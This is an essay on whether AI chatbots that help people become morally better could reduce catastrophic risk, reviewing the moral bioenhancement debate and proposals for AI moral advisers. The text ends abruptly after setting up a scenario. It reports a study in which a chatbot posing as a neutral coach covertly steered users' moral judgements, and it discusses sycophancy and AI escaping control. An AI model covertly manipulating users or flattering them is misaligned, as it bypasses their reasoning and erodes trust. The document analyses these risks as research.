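# Can AI that helps people become morally better reduce catastrophic risk?

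## What the strategy proposes and what it would have to achieve

Moral enhancement is any intervention meant to make people's judgments, desires or actions morally better. Parents and preachers have always attempted it. Philosophers use the term in a debate, under way since 2008, about whether drugs or genetic changes could do this, and part of that debate has since moved on to software. AI-assisted moral improvement is moral enhancement that uses an AI system, usually one that advises, questions or persuades someone in conversation.

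Catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that kills a large share of humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. Human decisions produce much of this risk, so AI that helps people become morally better might reduce it by improving those decisions. Most of the difficulty lies in saying which people would have to decide better, about what, and in what way.

### From drugs to advisers

Thomas Douglas (2008), in *Moral Enhancement*, argued that a treatment that improves a person's motives would tend to benefit the people around her. He was replying to opponents of biomedical enhancement, who had argued that people who make themselves cleverer or stronger harm everyone else by doing so. On his definition, someone morally enhances herself when she changes herself in a way that she could reasonably expect to improve her future motives as a whole. Any means would count, but he was interested in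 drugs and similar treatments. He proposed the modest step of weakening what he called counter-moral emotions, such as an aversion to certain racial groups or an impulse to violent aggression, which are either bad motives themselves or interfere with good ones.

Moral bioenhancement is moral enhancement by drugs, genetic modification or brain stimulation. Its best-known advocates, the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu, hold that civilisation may not survive its own technology without it. When they answered critics in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (2016), eight years after Douglas's paper, the treatments were still largely hypothetical. Savulescu also considered using AI. *AI as IA* (2025), a review of AI as an aid to human thought, recounts that he and Alberto Giubilini proposed in 2018 an artificial adviser that would work out what a person's own stated values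 imply. Two years later Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers preferred a Socratic partner that would prompt its user to think harder. Neither pair had a machine that could hold such a conversation with anyone on any subject, but large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, now can.

Douglas deliberately limited his definition of moral enhancement to motives, and he did not claim that an enhanced person would necessarily act better. That definition is sufficient for a philosopher asking whether enhancement is permissible. Anyone hoping to prevent a catastrophe needs more, because better motives can help only if they change how people act.

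### Tools that steer and tools that question

A content-directed tool moves its user towards moral views or values that someone chose in advance. For example, an animal charity might put a chatbot on its website to talk visitors out of eating meat. A process-directed tool aims to improve how its user reasons about a moral question and leaves the conclusion open. A nurse who cannot decide whether to report a friend's mistake, for instance, might ask a chatbot to give the strongest considerations on each side and to ask her what she has overlooked.

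People already use chatbots as the nurse does. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026), a study of how people discuss using them, found that some described working through ethical dilemmas with a chatbot. Several valued the chance to step back from their first emotional reaction. Others doubted that AI should have any part in shaping moral or religious beliefs.

A conversation's style is a poor guide to which kind of tool is being used. In the experiment reported in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), researchers told a chatbot to act as an "ethics dialogue coach with neutral position" while it discussed an immoral event with a user for about five minutes. The user had already rated the event on a scale from 1 to 9. The chatbot had to push ratings below 5 up and ratings above 5 down; for a rating of exactly 5, the direction was random.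 The researchers told it not to state the direction and to introduce weightier considerations through questions and comparisons. To the user, this would have looked much like Socratic inquiry, but it was content-directed because the researchers had set the direction for each user before the conversation began.

Some designs fall between the two kinds. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025) arranges proposals for moral assistants along a spectrum. At the "exhaustive" end, the machine works out the right answer and the person follows it. At the "auxiliary" end, users supply their own moral preferences and the system recommends how to live up to them, which is roughly what Giubilini and Savulescu had in mind. An auxiliary adviser doesn't impose values chosen by its designer, but it may not improve anyone's reasoning. The paper also raises the case of a user whose principles are unacceptable to begin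 with. That case is marginal for most purposes but central to catastrophic risk, because an adviser that faithfully served the values of a would-be mass murderer would increase the risk.

Designers may also deliberately combine steering with questioning. *The Art of Midwifery in LLMs* (2026) compared several characters a language model might adopt as a moral assistant. A "Virtue Exemplar" scored best overall, while a Socratic questioner did well on the rational side of the task but badly on emotional attunement. The paper recommends using the exemplar by default and switching to the questioner when a user explicitly asks to explore values. A product built on that advice would do some steering and some questioning, and its users might have trouble telling which it was doing at a given moment.

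### Where human-made catastrophe comes from

Moral enhancement can affect only the part of catastrophic risk that depends on human choices. It would not soften an asteroid impact, for example. The relevant choices also have very different motives. Douglas mentions climate change and war together, as problems that many moral theories would trace to bad or weak motives. But the motives behind a war have little in common with those behind burning fuel to heat a home, and neither resembles the motives of someone who sets out to kill millions.

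Misuse risk is the catastrophic risk from people who deliberately use powerful technology to cause mass harm, such as a small group that releases an engineered pathogen. Such people are few, and mostly unknown until they act. Almost everyone else already refuses to do anything of the kind, so a programme that made the average person more generous would barely reduce this danger. It would have to change the motives of a handful of individuals. They include what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, the few actors who would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them too. Douglas's idea of damping violent impulses suits them poorly, because he had in mind a man who lashes out after a mild provocation, and someone who spends two years culturing a virus is not acting on impulse.

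Conflict between powerful states depends on a much more visible group: heads of government, their advisers, and the officers who handle the weapons. Hardly any of them want a nuclear war, but they could still start one out of fear, pride or a wrong guess about the other side. The useful changes would therefore be traits such as patience in a crisis and a willingness to give weight to foreign lives. Better motives are harder to define here than they seem. Douglas observes that good motives vary with a person's role, so legal reasoning may suit a judge while love may suit a parent. A president who became more trusting while a rival did not might invite the attack she hoped to avoid. Voters matter too, because they decide whether a leader who compromises stays in office.

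Catastrophic harm can also come from choices that nobody intends to be harmful. A single drive to work does no measurable damage to the climate, but billions of such choices together are dangerous, as are votes that keep governments from restraining them. Researchers disagree about whether climate change alone could kill a large share of humanity, though it might also make wars and famines more likely. It would help if people cared more about strangers and people not yet born, enough to make some sacrifices for them. A great many people would have to change in this way, but no particular person is indispensable, and partial success counts. If a tenth of a population changes its habits or its votes, emissions may fall somewhat. Changing the minds of a tenth of the world's would-be mass killers might not prevent a catastrophe, because any one of the rest may be able to cause it.

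People in any of these groups could cause an accident with dangerous technology, including one in which an AI system escapes its makers' control. The person who takes a reckless shortcut might be a lone researcher, an executive racing a competitor or a minister racing another country.

### How many people AI systems already reach

Moral bioenhancement would be hard to deliver because somebody would have to invent a drug, test it, and persuade enough healthy people to take it. By contrast, a company that runs a popular chatbot can change how the chatbot discusses moral questions by altering its training or instructions, and the change then reaches everyone who uses it.

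OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), published in September, gives the company's audience as 1.2 billion weekly users, about one person in seven if each user is a different person. However, Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* points to a footnote in an earlier study by OpenAI and academic researchers, which counted signed-in users by account and other visitors by browser cookie. Somebody who had two accounts, or who used a phone and a laptop without signing in, could be counted twice. It is unclear how far the current figure relies on the same method. Google's chatbot has an audience of similar size. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that it passed a billion monthly users in October. The two figures should not be added together, because one is weekly and the other monthly, and many people use both chatbots.

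Far fewer conversations concern right and wrong. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) drew on a random sample of a million conversations with Claude, the company's chatbot, from March and April. In roughly 6 per cent of them, people wanted advice on what to do in their own lives. Anthropic sorted this advice into nine domains. Health, careers, relationships and money made up 76 per cent of it, and ethics shared the rest with parenting, law, spirituality and personal development, so ethics made up less than about 1.5 per cent of all conversations.

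That figure probably understates how often moral questions come up. Anthropic filed each conversation under its most prominent topic, so a quarrel over who should care for an ageing father would probably count as a relationship topic. It also left out general requests for opinions, which would exclude a question like whether eating meat is wrong. Even a small share of use on this scale means that people are already having a very large number of moral conversations with AI.

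### Five conditions

To count as a credible way of reducing catastrophic risk, AI-assisted moral improvement has to meet five conditions:

1. It changes what people do, and not only the opinions they state.
2. The change lasts long enough.
3. The change occurs in the people whose conduct bears on catastrophe.
4. The change goes in the right direction.
5. The new dangers it creates are smaller than the danger it removes.

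Opinions are much easier to measure than conduct. A researcher can collect moral ratings before and after a chat within 15 minutes, but nobody can run an experiment on who starts a nuclear war. To get evidence about conduct, researchers have to study substitutes, such as whether people cheat, give money away or reoffend, and these all differ from the acts that could cause a catastrophe. Records of chatbot use are extensive but provide limited evidence. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot tell from its transcripts whether Claude changed anyone's mind or what people did afterwards.

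How long a moral improvement must last depends on the danger. A leader's restraint might need to last only for the two weeks of a crisis, provided the leader has it when the crisis comes. Habits and voting patterns that affect the climate have to last for decades. A person who wants to build a weapon and knows how has to give up that wish for as long as they have the skill, which may be a lifetime.

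A tool that reaches a billion people may still miss those whose conduct matters to the risk. Anthropic cautions that Claude's users are not a representative sample of the population, and people who seek moral advice are a further selection from the users of any chatbot. Reach, effect and duration also multiply. If a tool reaches one in seven of the people who matter, changes the conduct of one in ten of those, and the change lasts in half of them, it has made a lasting difference to about 0.7 per cent of its targets. That might be worth the expense against a danger made of billions of small choices, but it would offer almost no protection against one that a single determined person can bring about.

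A large and lasting effect can still be in the wrong direction. In the five-minute chatbot experiment, the same instructions led some users to harsher judgements and others to milder ones, so a shift in ratings could not by itself count as moral improvement. Philosophers disagree about which motives are good, and the same change can help one person and harm another. Douglas notes that more sympathy may improve someone who feels little, but probably not someone already overwhelmed by it. He adds that impulsive aggression may be what a bystander needs when one person attacks another in the street. A tool that made everyone gentler would reduce this aggression in bystanders as well as attackers.

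Judging the last condition means comparing the harm the tool prevents with the harm it creates. A system that can move a billion people towards better values can probably also move them towards worse ones, if its owner wants that or makes a mistake. It might manipulate people, influencing them by bypassing or exploiting their reasoning instead of engaging it. It might also contribute to value lock-in, in which one set of values persists for an extremely long time and hardly anyone can correct it. These dangers depend on the design. A process-directed tool may well prevent less harm than a content-directed one but also create less, so the two have to be judged separately.

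## The case that human motives must improve if civilisation is to survive

Those five conditions would hardly matter if people could keep civilisation safe with the motives they already have. Persson and Savulescu, in *Unfit for the Future* (2012), argue that they cannot. The book grew out of a 2008 paper in which the two philosophers warned against making people cleverer without also making them better. *The Duty to be Morally Enhanced* (2017) condenses the position into a few pages. Together the three works contain an argument with six premises:

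1. Harming people is easier than benefiting them to the same extent.
2. Technology multiplies the power to harm and puts it into more hands.
3. Human moral psychology evolved in small groups with simple tools, so it favours kin, familiar people and the near future, and hardly responds to large numbers.
4. People with these motives and this power are in serious danger of causing an irreversible catastrophe, even if very few of them want one.
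5. Moral education and social reform alone will probably not improve motives fast enough to prevent it.
6. Altruism and the sense of justice have a biological basis, so biomedical treatments could in principle strengthen them.

Persson and Savulescu conclude that people have a duty to look for safe and affordable means of moral enhancement, including biomedical ones, and to use any they find. (They would accept compulsion in some cases, which has caused a separate dispute about freedom.) The duty follows from the principle that someone who ought to do something, and who could make herself more likely to do it without serious side effects, ought to take that step too. On their definition, a moral enhancement must strengthen a person's wish to do what she thinks right for its own sake. Swimming lessons would not count, although they make it easier to rescue a drowning child, and neither would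 the threat of a fine.

They are most concerned about ultimate harm, their term for making worthwhile life on Earth impossible forever. They consider it indefinitely bad because it would prevent an indefinitely large number of good lives. Ultimate harm is narrower than catastrophic risk. A plague that killed half of humanity would be a catastrophe but not ultimate harm, because the survivors could still have worthwhile lives and descendants.

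### The ease of doing harm

Persson and Savulescu (2011) argue in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* that opportunities to do great harm are far more common than opportunities to do great good. For example, anyone who drives through a crowded city today could kill several people, but hardly anyone will get a chance to save as many, because that requires a threat to their lives and somebody in a position to stop it. Their more general reason is that a living body depends on countless conditions at once, so removing any one of them is enough to kill it, while keeping it alive requires all of them.

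From this they infer that killing someone does more harm than saving someone does good, even when both take equal effort. A killer deprives the victim of every good year she had left, while a rescuer removes only one threat to a person whose remaining years still depend on everything else that keeps her alive.

In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2010), the bioethicist John Harris rejects the asymmetry between killing and saving lives. The 2008 paper had cited a gunman who killed 32 people in a few minutes at an American university, and added that people can almost never save 32 lives in that time. Harris responds with the example of a passenger who, in December 2009, overpowered a man trying to blow up an airliner with 290 people on board. He adds that giving 32 children polio vaccine on sugar lumps takes about as long as the shooting did. Wiping out a disease through vaccination can also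 save lives indefinitely.

Persson and Savulescu reply that passengers can save a plane by overpowering a bomber only if there is one aboard, and that few people ever meet one. The campaign that eradicated smallpox ran from 1967 to 1977 and had to reach every country, whereas colonial settlers had spread the disease with infected blankets. They estimate that the campaign saved roughly 300 million lives in those ten years, and argue that terrorists releasing the virus at major airports could kill as many people much faster. That estimate understates the campaign's benefit, because eradication has kept preventing deaths every year since. Their better point is that a vaccine protects people against one disease, and an attacker can choose another.

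Persson and Savulescu's treatment of charity is less convincing. They accept that most people in rich countries could fairly easily save about 1,350 lives in a lifetime by giving to the best aid agencies, but say this is possible only because of extreme inequality and because other people have already built the agencies. To compare helping with harming fairly, they argue, we would have to imagine a world with equally efficient "harm agencies" and no laws to restrain them. But the risk of catastrophe depends on the world as it is, with its laws and aid agencies. They themselves observe that laws and security measures discourage pilots, doctors and chefs, who have hundreds of lives in their hands, from abusing their position. Such measures can work without making people morally better.

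Harris shows that large benefits can be quick and common. But a person acting alone will still usually find it easier to do great harm than great good, and some harms cannot be undone. The rest of the argument needs only this narrower claim. Harris remarks that a good person could save the world by killing whoever is about to destroy it, but Persson and Savulescu answer that this would protect the world only until the next attempt. How much danger this asymmetry between harm and good creates is an empirical question that depends on our defences.

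### More power, and cleverer people to use it

In the middle of the twentieth century a few states acquired the means to destroy civilisation. Persson and Savulescu expect that perhaps millions of people will have such means during this century, through biological weapons or other new technologies. They often cite Australian scientists who accidentally produced a strain of mousepox that killed almost every infected mouse, and then published the work. Ordinary smallpox kills about 30 per cent of those who catch it. Terrorists who altered it in the same way might raise the death rate to nearly 100 per cent, and they could spread the virus for a week or more before anyone fell ill. People who kill with such weapons also don't see the bloodshed, which removes a natural restraint on killing.

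Few critics of Persson and Savulescu deny that technology has increased the power to harm. The claim that this power will spread to very large numbers of people is a forecast, and it depends partly on how well governments control materials and knowledge. A result in mice also does not establish what an altered human virus would do. Persson and Savulescu quote the astronomer Martin Rees, who in 2003 gave civilisation no better than even odds of surviving the century, but they acknowledge that he may have exaggerated.

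The main theme of the 2008 paper was that anything that speeds up science might bring such weapons sooner. Drugs or genetic changes that made people more intelligent would accelerate research, and a few malevolent people would get hold of the results. Persson and Savulescu therefore called scientific progress "in one respect for the worse" until effective moral enhancement arrived. They compared this progress to a lottery with a 2 per cent chance of a small gain and a 1 per cent chance of losing everything, and thought it would be almost crazy to enter such a lottery.

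The bioethicist Elizabeth Fenton argued that slowing science would also delay moral enhancement by drugs or genes, which would require a great deal of new science. In *The perils of failing to enhance* (2010), she also rejected the comparison with a lottery. In her view, scientific progress may offer only small gains to people who already live well, but somebody facing disease or crop failure stands to gain enormously. Staying out of the lottery also has risks, because cleverer scientists might find a solution to climate change that present ones will miss. Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, likewise argue that the proposal to slow science threatens the development of moral enhancement. *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* (2014) questions whether anyone can pursue cognitive and moral enhancement separately, since helping someone flourish intellectually partly involves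 giving her certain moral goods.

Persson and Savulescu replied in 2011 that they had never asked anyone to halt research. They argued that a change can be worse in one respect and better overall, and they wanted science to accelerate if possible, with some of the effort going to moral enhancement. Critics had some excuse for misreading them, because the 2008 paper says, in a passage Fenton quotes, that even the ordinary growth of scientific knowledge "will be bad for us". The 2011 reply also mentions their later speculation that technological development became bad on balance once it made ultimate harm possible, and will remain so until people can handle it responsibly.

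Fenton's objection succeeds against any plan to hold science back until people are morally better. But it does not refute the more modest view that greater intelligence can increase the danger if motives stay the same, so some research should aim to improve motives.

### Catastrophe without malice

Harris objected early on that malice is not the only possible cause of a catastrophe, quoting Rees's remark that "in a global village there will be global village idiots", one of whom could be too many. If malice were the only cause, most people's motives would be irrelevant to the danger. Persson and Savulescu agreed that incompetence and negligence matter too, but said they had claimed only that moral improvement was necessary to remove the danger, not that it would be sufficient.

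Their later exchange with the philosopher William MacAskill develops this point. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill argued that we have reason to be optimistic about the very long run, since people sometimes do good simply because it is good but rarely do bad things simply because they are bad. Even those who commit atrocities usually want something else, such as power or status. He infers that the best possible futures are much more likely than the worst, because people will aim for the best and hardly anyone will aim for the worst.

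Persson and Savulescu (2024), in *On the prospects of longtermism*, accept his account of motives and reject what he infers from it. They describe three ways in which people could bring about a terrible future without wanting it:

- **As a means.** A government might use nuclear or biological weapons to gain power or wealth.
- **As a side-effect.** People who care mostly about their own families and countries may pursue small benefits for them at a large cost to strangers, especially strangers not yet born.
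- **By mistake.** Nobody can foresee all the effects of an advanced technology, or of billions of people acting at once. If things can go badly in many more ways than they can go well, unforeseen effects will tend to be harmful.

They add that comparing the best future with the worst tells us little about the futures in between. Even if the best is more likely than the worst, some moderately bad future might be the most likely of all. Losses also tend to last longer than gains, because a good life needs food, shelter and medicine every day, while death is permanent. And suffering can be more intense than any pleasure, as MacAskill himself concedes.

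This is a good answer to MacAskill, because the rarity of pure malice does not make the future safe. But it gives no estimate of how likely a catastrophe is, and it weakens the link between danger and bad motives. A technician who starts a war by misreading a radar screen may have excellent motives but lack training or a better screen. Persson and Savulescu argue that motives can lead to mistakes through wishful thinking, because people who badly want something for their own side tend to underestimate the harm it may do to others. That must account for some disasters, but not all. At the end of the paper, they say that people may also need cognitive enhancement to predict the consequences of their actions. They also doubt that concern for the distant future will ever dominate worldwide while people remain so partial.

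Improving motives might therefore be very useful without being necessary. If safeguards could stop both malicious and careless people, civilisation might survive with people much as they are. To rule that out, Persson and Savulescu have to show that people whose motives have not improved will not build and maintain such safeguards, and they rely on an argument from evolution to do so.

### Motives that evolved in small groups

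Savulescu and Persson (2012), in a magazine article drawn from their book, write that for most of their history people lived in groups of no more than about 150. Evolution favoured those who cared for their children and siblings, who share about half their genes, and for neighbours who helped them in return. Cheats could easily have exploited someone who was equally generous to every stranger. People can feel intense compassion for a sufferer in front of them, but they feel about as much sympathy for a hundred victims as for one. Helping all hundred may require a hundred times as much of them, so they become willing to do less for each.

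Time has a similar effect. A patient feels great relief when a hospital postpones a painful operation by a day, even though she is hardly more likely to avoid it. People also feel responsible for an outcome in proportion to how much they caused it, so when many people wear out a lawn by walking across it, each feels hardly any guilt. They feel similarly little guilt about their own part in climate change.

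Persson and Savulescu treat climate change as a giant version of the tragedy of the commons. In the original story, herdsmen share a pasture that will fail unless they all graze fewer cattle. A herdsman who cuts back alone loses income, and the others' cattle eat the grass he saved. Holding back makes sense for him only if he trusts enough of the others to do the same. He might trust them in a village, but among billions of people, trust is weaker and cheats are harder to spot.

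A government could impose the necessary limits by law, but in a democracy voters have to tolerate them. Defenders of democracy sometimes appeal to the jury theorem. Suppose each voter independently has a probability *p* of choosing the better of two policies. If *p* is above one half, the chance that the majority chooses correctly approaches certainty as the number of voters grows. With *p* at 0.51, a majority of 1,001 voters will be right about 74 per cent of the time, and a majority of 100,001 almost always. Savulescu and Persson point out that the reverse holds when *p* is below one half. If partiality and short-sightedness push *p* down to 0.49, a large electorate is almost certain to choose the worse policy.

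The mathematics is correct, but it assumes that voters make their errors independently. Real voters listen to the same parties and broadcasters, so we cannot conclude that a majority of them is almost certain to be right or almost certain to be wrong. Finding out whether voters are right less than half the time on questions like climate policy requires evidence from elections and cannot be done from evolutionary theory. Democracies have sometimes accepted long-term limits. In 2008, for example, Britain's Parliament made targets for cutting emissions legally binding.

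Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell make the most direct challenge to this use of evolution. Buchanan had praised *Unfit for the Future*, and both agree that people's present morality may be inadequate to modern dangers, but they dispute how hard it is to change. They argue that a trait's evolutionary history explains why people have it, but how much it can change depends on how it works now, and culture can shape it in ways its origin would not suggest. As examples, they cite the abolition of slavery and the decline of war, in which people extended moral concern well beyond their own group. On their account, people become more inclusive when they are safe from violence, scarcity and disease. They therefore expect better institutions and ordinary moral progress to do more good than biomedical treatment, with less risk, though they do not rule out treatment.

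João Fabiano defends moral enhancement against this view in *Probing the risks of moral enhancement* (2018), a doctoral thesis that Savulescu supervised and Buchanan examined. Fabiano argues that a strict preference for traditional methods would require unreasonable confidence in them, because ordinary politics would have to cope with dangers unlike any it has met before. The historical successes were also slow and hard-won, and abolition in the United States took a civil war. A general decline in violence would give little protection if one aggressive state acquired the worst weapons. Fabiano would therefore pursue moral enhancement alongside traditional progress.

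The case for using both enhancement and ordinary moral progress is reasonable, but it doesn't show that ordinary progress will fail. Enhancement also faces some of the same obstacles. A slaveholder offered a drug that would make him see his slaves as equals would probably have refused it, and the ruler of an aggressive state might refuse it too. Buchanan and Powell's theory also has a difficulty. If people are inclusive mainly when they feel safe, their concern for outsiders may shrink in a famine or an arms race, when it is most needed.

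Persson and Savulescu have good grounds for saying that people tend to favour those close to them in space and time. It is an empirical question whether this tendency is too rigid for culture and institutions to overcome, and the historical evidence so far is mixed.

### Whether education is too slow

Persson and Savulescu argue that moral education works slowly, citing the fact that people still commit genocide more than two thousand years after Buddha, Confucius and Socrates taught. They attribute this slowness to weakness of will, meaning that people can learn what is good without wanting it strongly enough to overcome selfishness and hostility to outsiders. They add that neither reasoning with psychopaths nor treating them with cognitive therapy has made them care more about others.

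Harris thinks that education has done much better than this. He says that within a century, teaching, public disapproval and law have greatly reduced racism, which now affects only a minority of people in a virulent form. Persson and Savulescu reply that many people have merely learned to hide their hostility, and that the killings in Rwanda and the former Yugoslavia in the 1990s showed how quickly it can return. Yet they also cite a calculation by the psychologist Steven Pinker that the wars of the twentieth century would have killed two billion people, instead of 100 million, if they had killed as large a share of the population as those of a typical tribal society. This supports Harris, because the difference was not due to drugs or gene editing. Persson and Savulescu answer that weapons have become so powerful that a single outbreak of violence might now be enough to cause a catastrophe.

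Their reply defends the claim that moral progress has been too slow, but it does not support the biomedical alternative. They admit that discovering how to enhance people morally with drugs or genes will take time, "quite possibly too much time". An undeveloped method may turn out slower than one that has worked slowly, and we cannot infer from the urgency of both which will be faster.

Their evidence that altruism has a biological basis is uneven. They cite a correlation between identical twins in their sense of justice, and the claim that women are on average more altruistic than men. A sex difference would prove little by itself, because families also raise boys and girls differently. Some biological basis is still very likely, since every disposition depends on the brain. That makes treatment possible in principle, but it doesn't show that anyone can change altruism precisely or without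 damaging something else.

### When the remedy goes wrong

Andersson (2014) argues in *Moral Enhancement Won't Work For The Very Reason It Is Claimed To Be Desirable* that the moral defects that make enhancement necessary would also stop people from adopting it. If voters will not pay more for fuel to protect their descendants, they may not submit to a treatment that would make them willing to pay. Persson and Savulescu call a related worry the bootstrapping problem: morally imperfect people will have to develop and apply any enhancement, so they may misuse it. They have no complete answer, but argue that leaving human nature alone is riskier and that the process should become safer as the people in charge of it improve. The early stages would then be the most dangerous, because those people would not yet have improved.

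Even well-meaning people could do harm with moral bioenhancement. The philosopher Nicholas Agar is willing to accept that it may be permissible in principle, but objects to its probable effects in practice. Good moral judgement depends on several capacities working together, including sympathy, a sense of fairness and the ability to reason. A drug would probably strengthen some of them and leave the rest unchanged. Someone with greatly heightened sympathy but an ordinary sense of justice might, for instance, give everything to the victim in front of her and neglect a larger number elsewhere. Agar expects such uneven changes to make people's moral judgements worse, and so to increase the dangers that enhancement is supposed to reduce.

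Fabiano favours enhancement but has a similar worry about cooperation. He thinks a drug that made individuals much more cooperative could easily make war more likely, because people often cooperate most closely with their own group against another. The drug might strengthen loyalty within each country and leave the countries more hostile to one another. Persson and Savulescu report that oxytocin, a hormone linked with trust and bonding, seems to bias people towards their own group in this way.

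Fabiano also fears that a mistake would be hard to undo. People normally correct a bad policy when they come to dislike its results. An enhancement that works on motivation may change what they like, including whether they want further enhancement, so the people best placed to notice the error may no longer want to correct it. He recommends a framework that draws on virtue theory, the branch of ethics concerned with good character. Designers would seek a balance among traits instead of increasing any one of them as far as possible, and would allow for the chance that their moral views are mistaken. He considers enhancement extremely desirable if designers follow such a framework. His case therefore depends on designers being able to predict how a change in individuals will affect relations between groups, which he thinks is difficult.

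Persson and Savulescu can accept much of this. They call their proposal "cautious" and acknowledge that moral bioenhancement could be misused, would not be enough by itself, and may never work. They also say moral reasoning has to direct it, because people can become more altruistic without knowing which people or animals to care about. In their reply to Harris, they wrote that it would be "all well and good" if cognitive means could achieve the necessary improvement. They therefore need the claim about biology only to support one kind of treatment. If the danger is as great as they believe, they have the same reason to want a method that widens people's concern through conversation, provided it works faster than moral education has so far.

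## The case for AI as a moral adviser

Savulescu was already working on a method of this kind. Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence*, start from the ways people fail to meet their own moral standards. A shopper who cares about hens chooses eggs by the picture on the box because she has no time to find out how the farm treats its birds. Someone who believes in equality may still judge people through racist intuitions, and a peaceful man may turn aggressive when his blood sugar is low. Governments fall short too. In the 1990s, the authorities in Zaire and India used soldiers to enforce quarantine during outbreaks of bubonic plague, but nobody did the same for HIV, tuberculosis or malaria, which caused more illness and death.

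None of these people needs new values. They need facts, time and steadier attention, and software can supply some of that without a drug and without forcing anyone. The user can ignore the advice or switch the adviser off. She can also judge it from outside. A drug that changes her motives changes the person who has to decide whether it worked, which was Fabiano's worry, but advice leaves her free to compare it with what she already thinks. (Giubilini and Savulescu admit that this check is imperfect, because the adviser applies criteria that she gave it.)

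On Persson and Savulescu's definition, an adviser that only supplied facts would not be a moral enhancement, because, like swimming lessons, it would only help people do what they already want to do. Lara and Deckers (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, concede that AI cannot directly correct a weak will or an overpowering emotion, but they expect it to affect motives indirectly. Good arguments sometimes change what people value. Virtual reality might make the suffering of distant strangers more vivid, and people may be prouder of a decision they reached themselves than of one they were given. These are reasonable hypotheses, but Lara and Deckers had no evidence that users would behave better, because the system they described did not yet exist.

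### Advice based on the user's own values

Giubilini and Savulescu modelled their adviser on the "ideal observer", which the philosopher Roderick Firth used in 1952 to explain what moral statements mean. Firth held that to call an act wrong is to say that an ideal observer would react to it in a certain way. This observer knows every non-moral fact and can hold them all in mind at once. It has no personal stake and no passions, it judges consistently, and in other respects it is like a normal person. No person fits this description, but Giubilini and Savulescu think software could come closer to it than people do.

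Their adviser would begin by asking the user for her principles. If she could not state them, it would ask what she thought right in various situations and infer rules from her answers. It would then gather the facts relevant to those principles, estimate the consequences of each option, rank the options by how well they fit her principles, and leave the decision to her. Its advice is therefore conditional on the user's principles, so a utilitarian and a Catholic could get opposite answers from the same facts.

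Lara and Deckers object that this leaves the user with too little to do. Once she has chosen her values, she can only accept or reject each recommendation, and she doesn't need to understand how it follows from them. She may also become less likely to question her values if a reliable machine keeps basing its advice on them. Giubilini and Savulescu expect surprising advice to prevent this. A user who says she wants to do as much good as possible might be advised to give away half her income. She might then decide to give a third, or conclude that she does not hold that principle after all, but either way she would have to think about her values.

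*Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* (Giubilini, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024), which Savulescu also co-wrote, raises a different objection to the earlier design, which is that it treats values as fixed and assumes that people can report them. People often find out what they value by having to choose. An environmentalist may not know whether visiting her family matters more to her than avoiding the emissions until she has to decide whether to book the flight. The paper therefore proposes iSAGE, a language model trained further on material about one person. She would choose the material, which might include her reflections on ethical questions, her social media posts and transcripts of conversations about dilemmas. The model would infer her values, follow them as they changed, and advise her accordingly. It could run on her own computer to protect her privacy.

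iSAGE was a proposal and not a working system. As evidence that it might be feasible, Giubilini and colleagues cite a study in which language models judged users' preferences from profiles with over 80 per cent accuracy, counting only the answers in which the models had high confidence. However, predicting what someone prefers is different from knowing what she values, because a record of her behaviour includes her lapses.

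In *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, Lang (2025) tries to deal with this. His adviser would keep one model of the user as she is and another of the person she wants to become, and its advice would aim to narrow the gap. Suppose she has told it she wants to be a vegetarian, and now asks whether to eat the meat that a generous host has cooked. The adviser reminds her of her aim, and she replies that she no longer has it. The adviser may have misunderstood her from the start, she may have really changed her mind, or she may be making an excuse. It will help her rationalise if it always takes her word, but hold her to values she has outgrown if it never does.

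Lang's answer is "co-reasoning", in which the adviser and the user must give each other reasons. The adviser points to patterns in her record, and she supplies what it cannot observe, such as her feelings and what has happened to her since. A sudden, large and poorly explained change of values needs more support than a small one. When the evidence is unclear, the adviser doesn't change its picture of her, and it never overrules her decision. Lang concedes that in the hardest cases an excuse and a change of heart may sound almost identical, so the design requires skill at telling them apart, which close friends often lack.

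### Tools that question the user's values

Lara and Deckers's Socratic assistant would start without a list of values. The user would propose an answer to her problem, and the assistant would examine it. Besides asking questions, it would point out claims that the evidence contradicts, words she is using in two senses, and errors of logic. It would tell her when her view differs from common opinion or from the main ethical theories, and warn her if she was too tired to decide well. She would make the final decision, and the assistant would then advise her on how to carry it out.

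This assistant is the clearest example of a process-directed tool, but it is hard to make such a tool completely neutral because, as Lang points out, something has to determine which questions it asks. Giubilini and colleagues suspect that the assistant's emphasis on logical rigour would give emotion too small a part in moral reasoning.

*Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* (Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent tool, a working prototype called CONSIDER that argues against its user in disputes such as abortion, immigration and war. The user picks a topic and narrows it to a concrete question. One AI agent asks what she believes, why, and how strongly, then writes a summary for her to correct. A second agent uses the summary to construct a realistic opponent, with its own core values and points on which it will not give way. A third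 argues with her from that position, and others analyse the transcript to show where the two sides agreed and differed. The designers fixed the opponent's position in advance because AI systems tend to agree with their users whatever the merits, a tendency called sycophancy, and the opponent might otherwise drift towards her view during the conversation.

The rationale for CONSIDER comes from John Stuart Mill, who argued that an opposing view may be true, partly true, or at least help people understand why they reject it. The tool is not meant to convert anyone. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues criticise chatbots whose designers count a move to the middle of an opinion scale as success, since someone who goes from 7 to 4 on immigration may have reconsidered or may just be tired. They have not yet tested how their own tool affects users. Sixteen experts who tried it in February 2026 helped identify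 the risks that users might become more entrenched, treat the exchange as a contest to be won, or come to prefer arguing with a machine to arguing with people.

### One decision, three advisers

Suppose a scientist accidentally discovers how to make an animal virus much deadlier. Publishing could help others prepare vaccines, but could also help someone make a weapon. Her junior colleague needs the paper to get a job, and a rival laboratory may be close to the same result.

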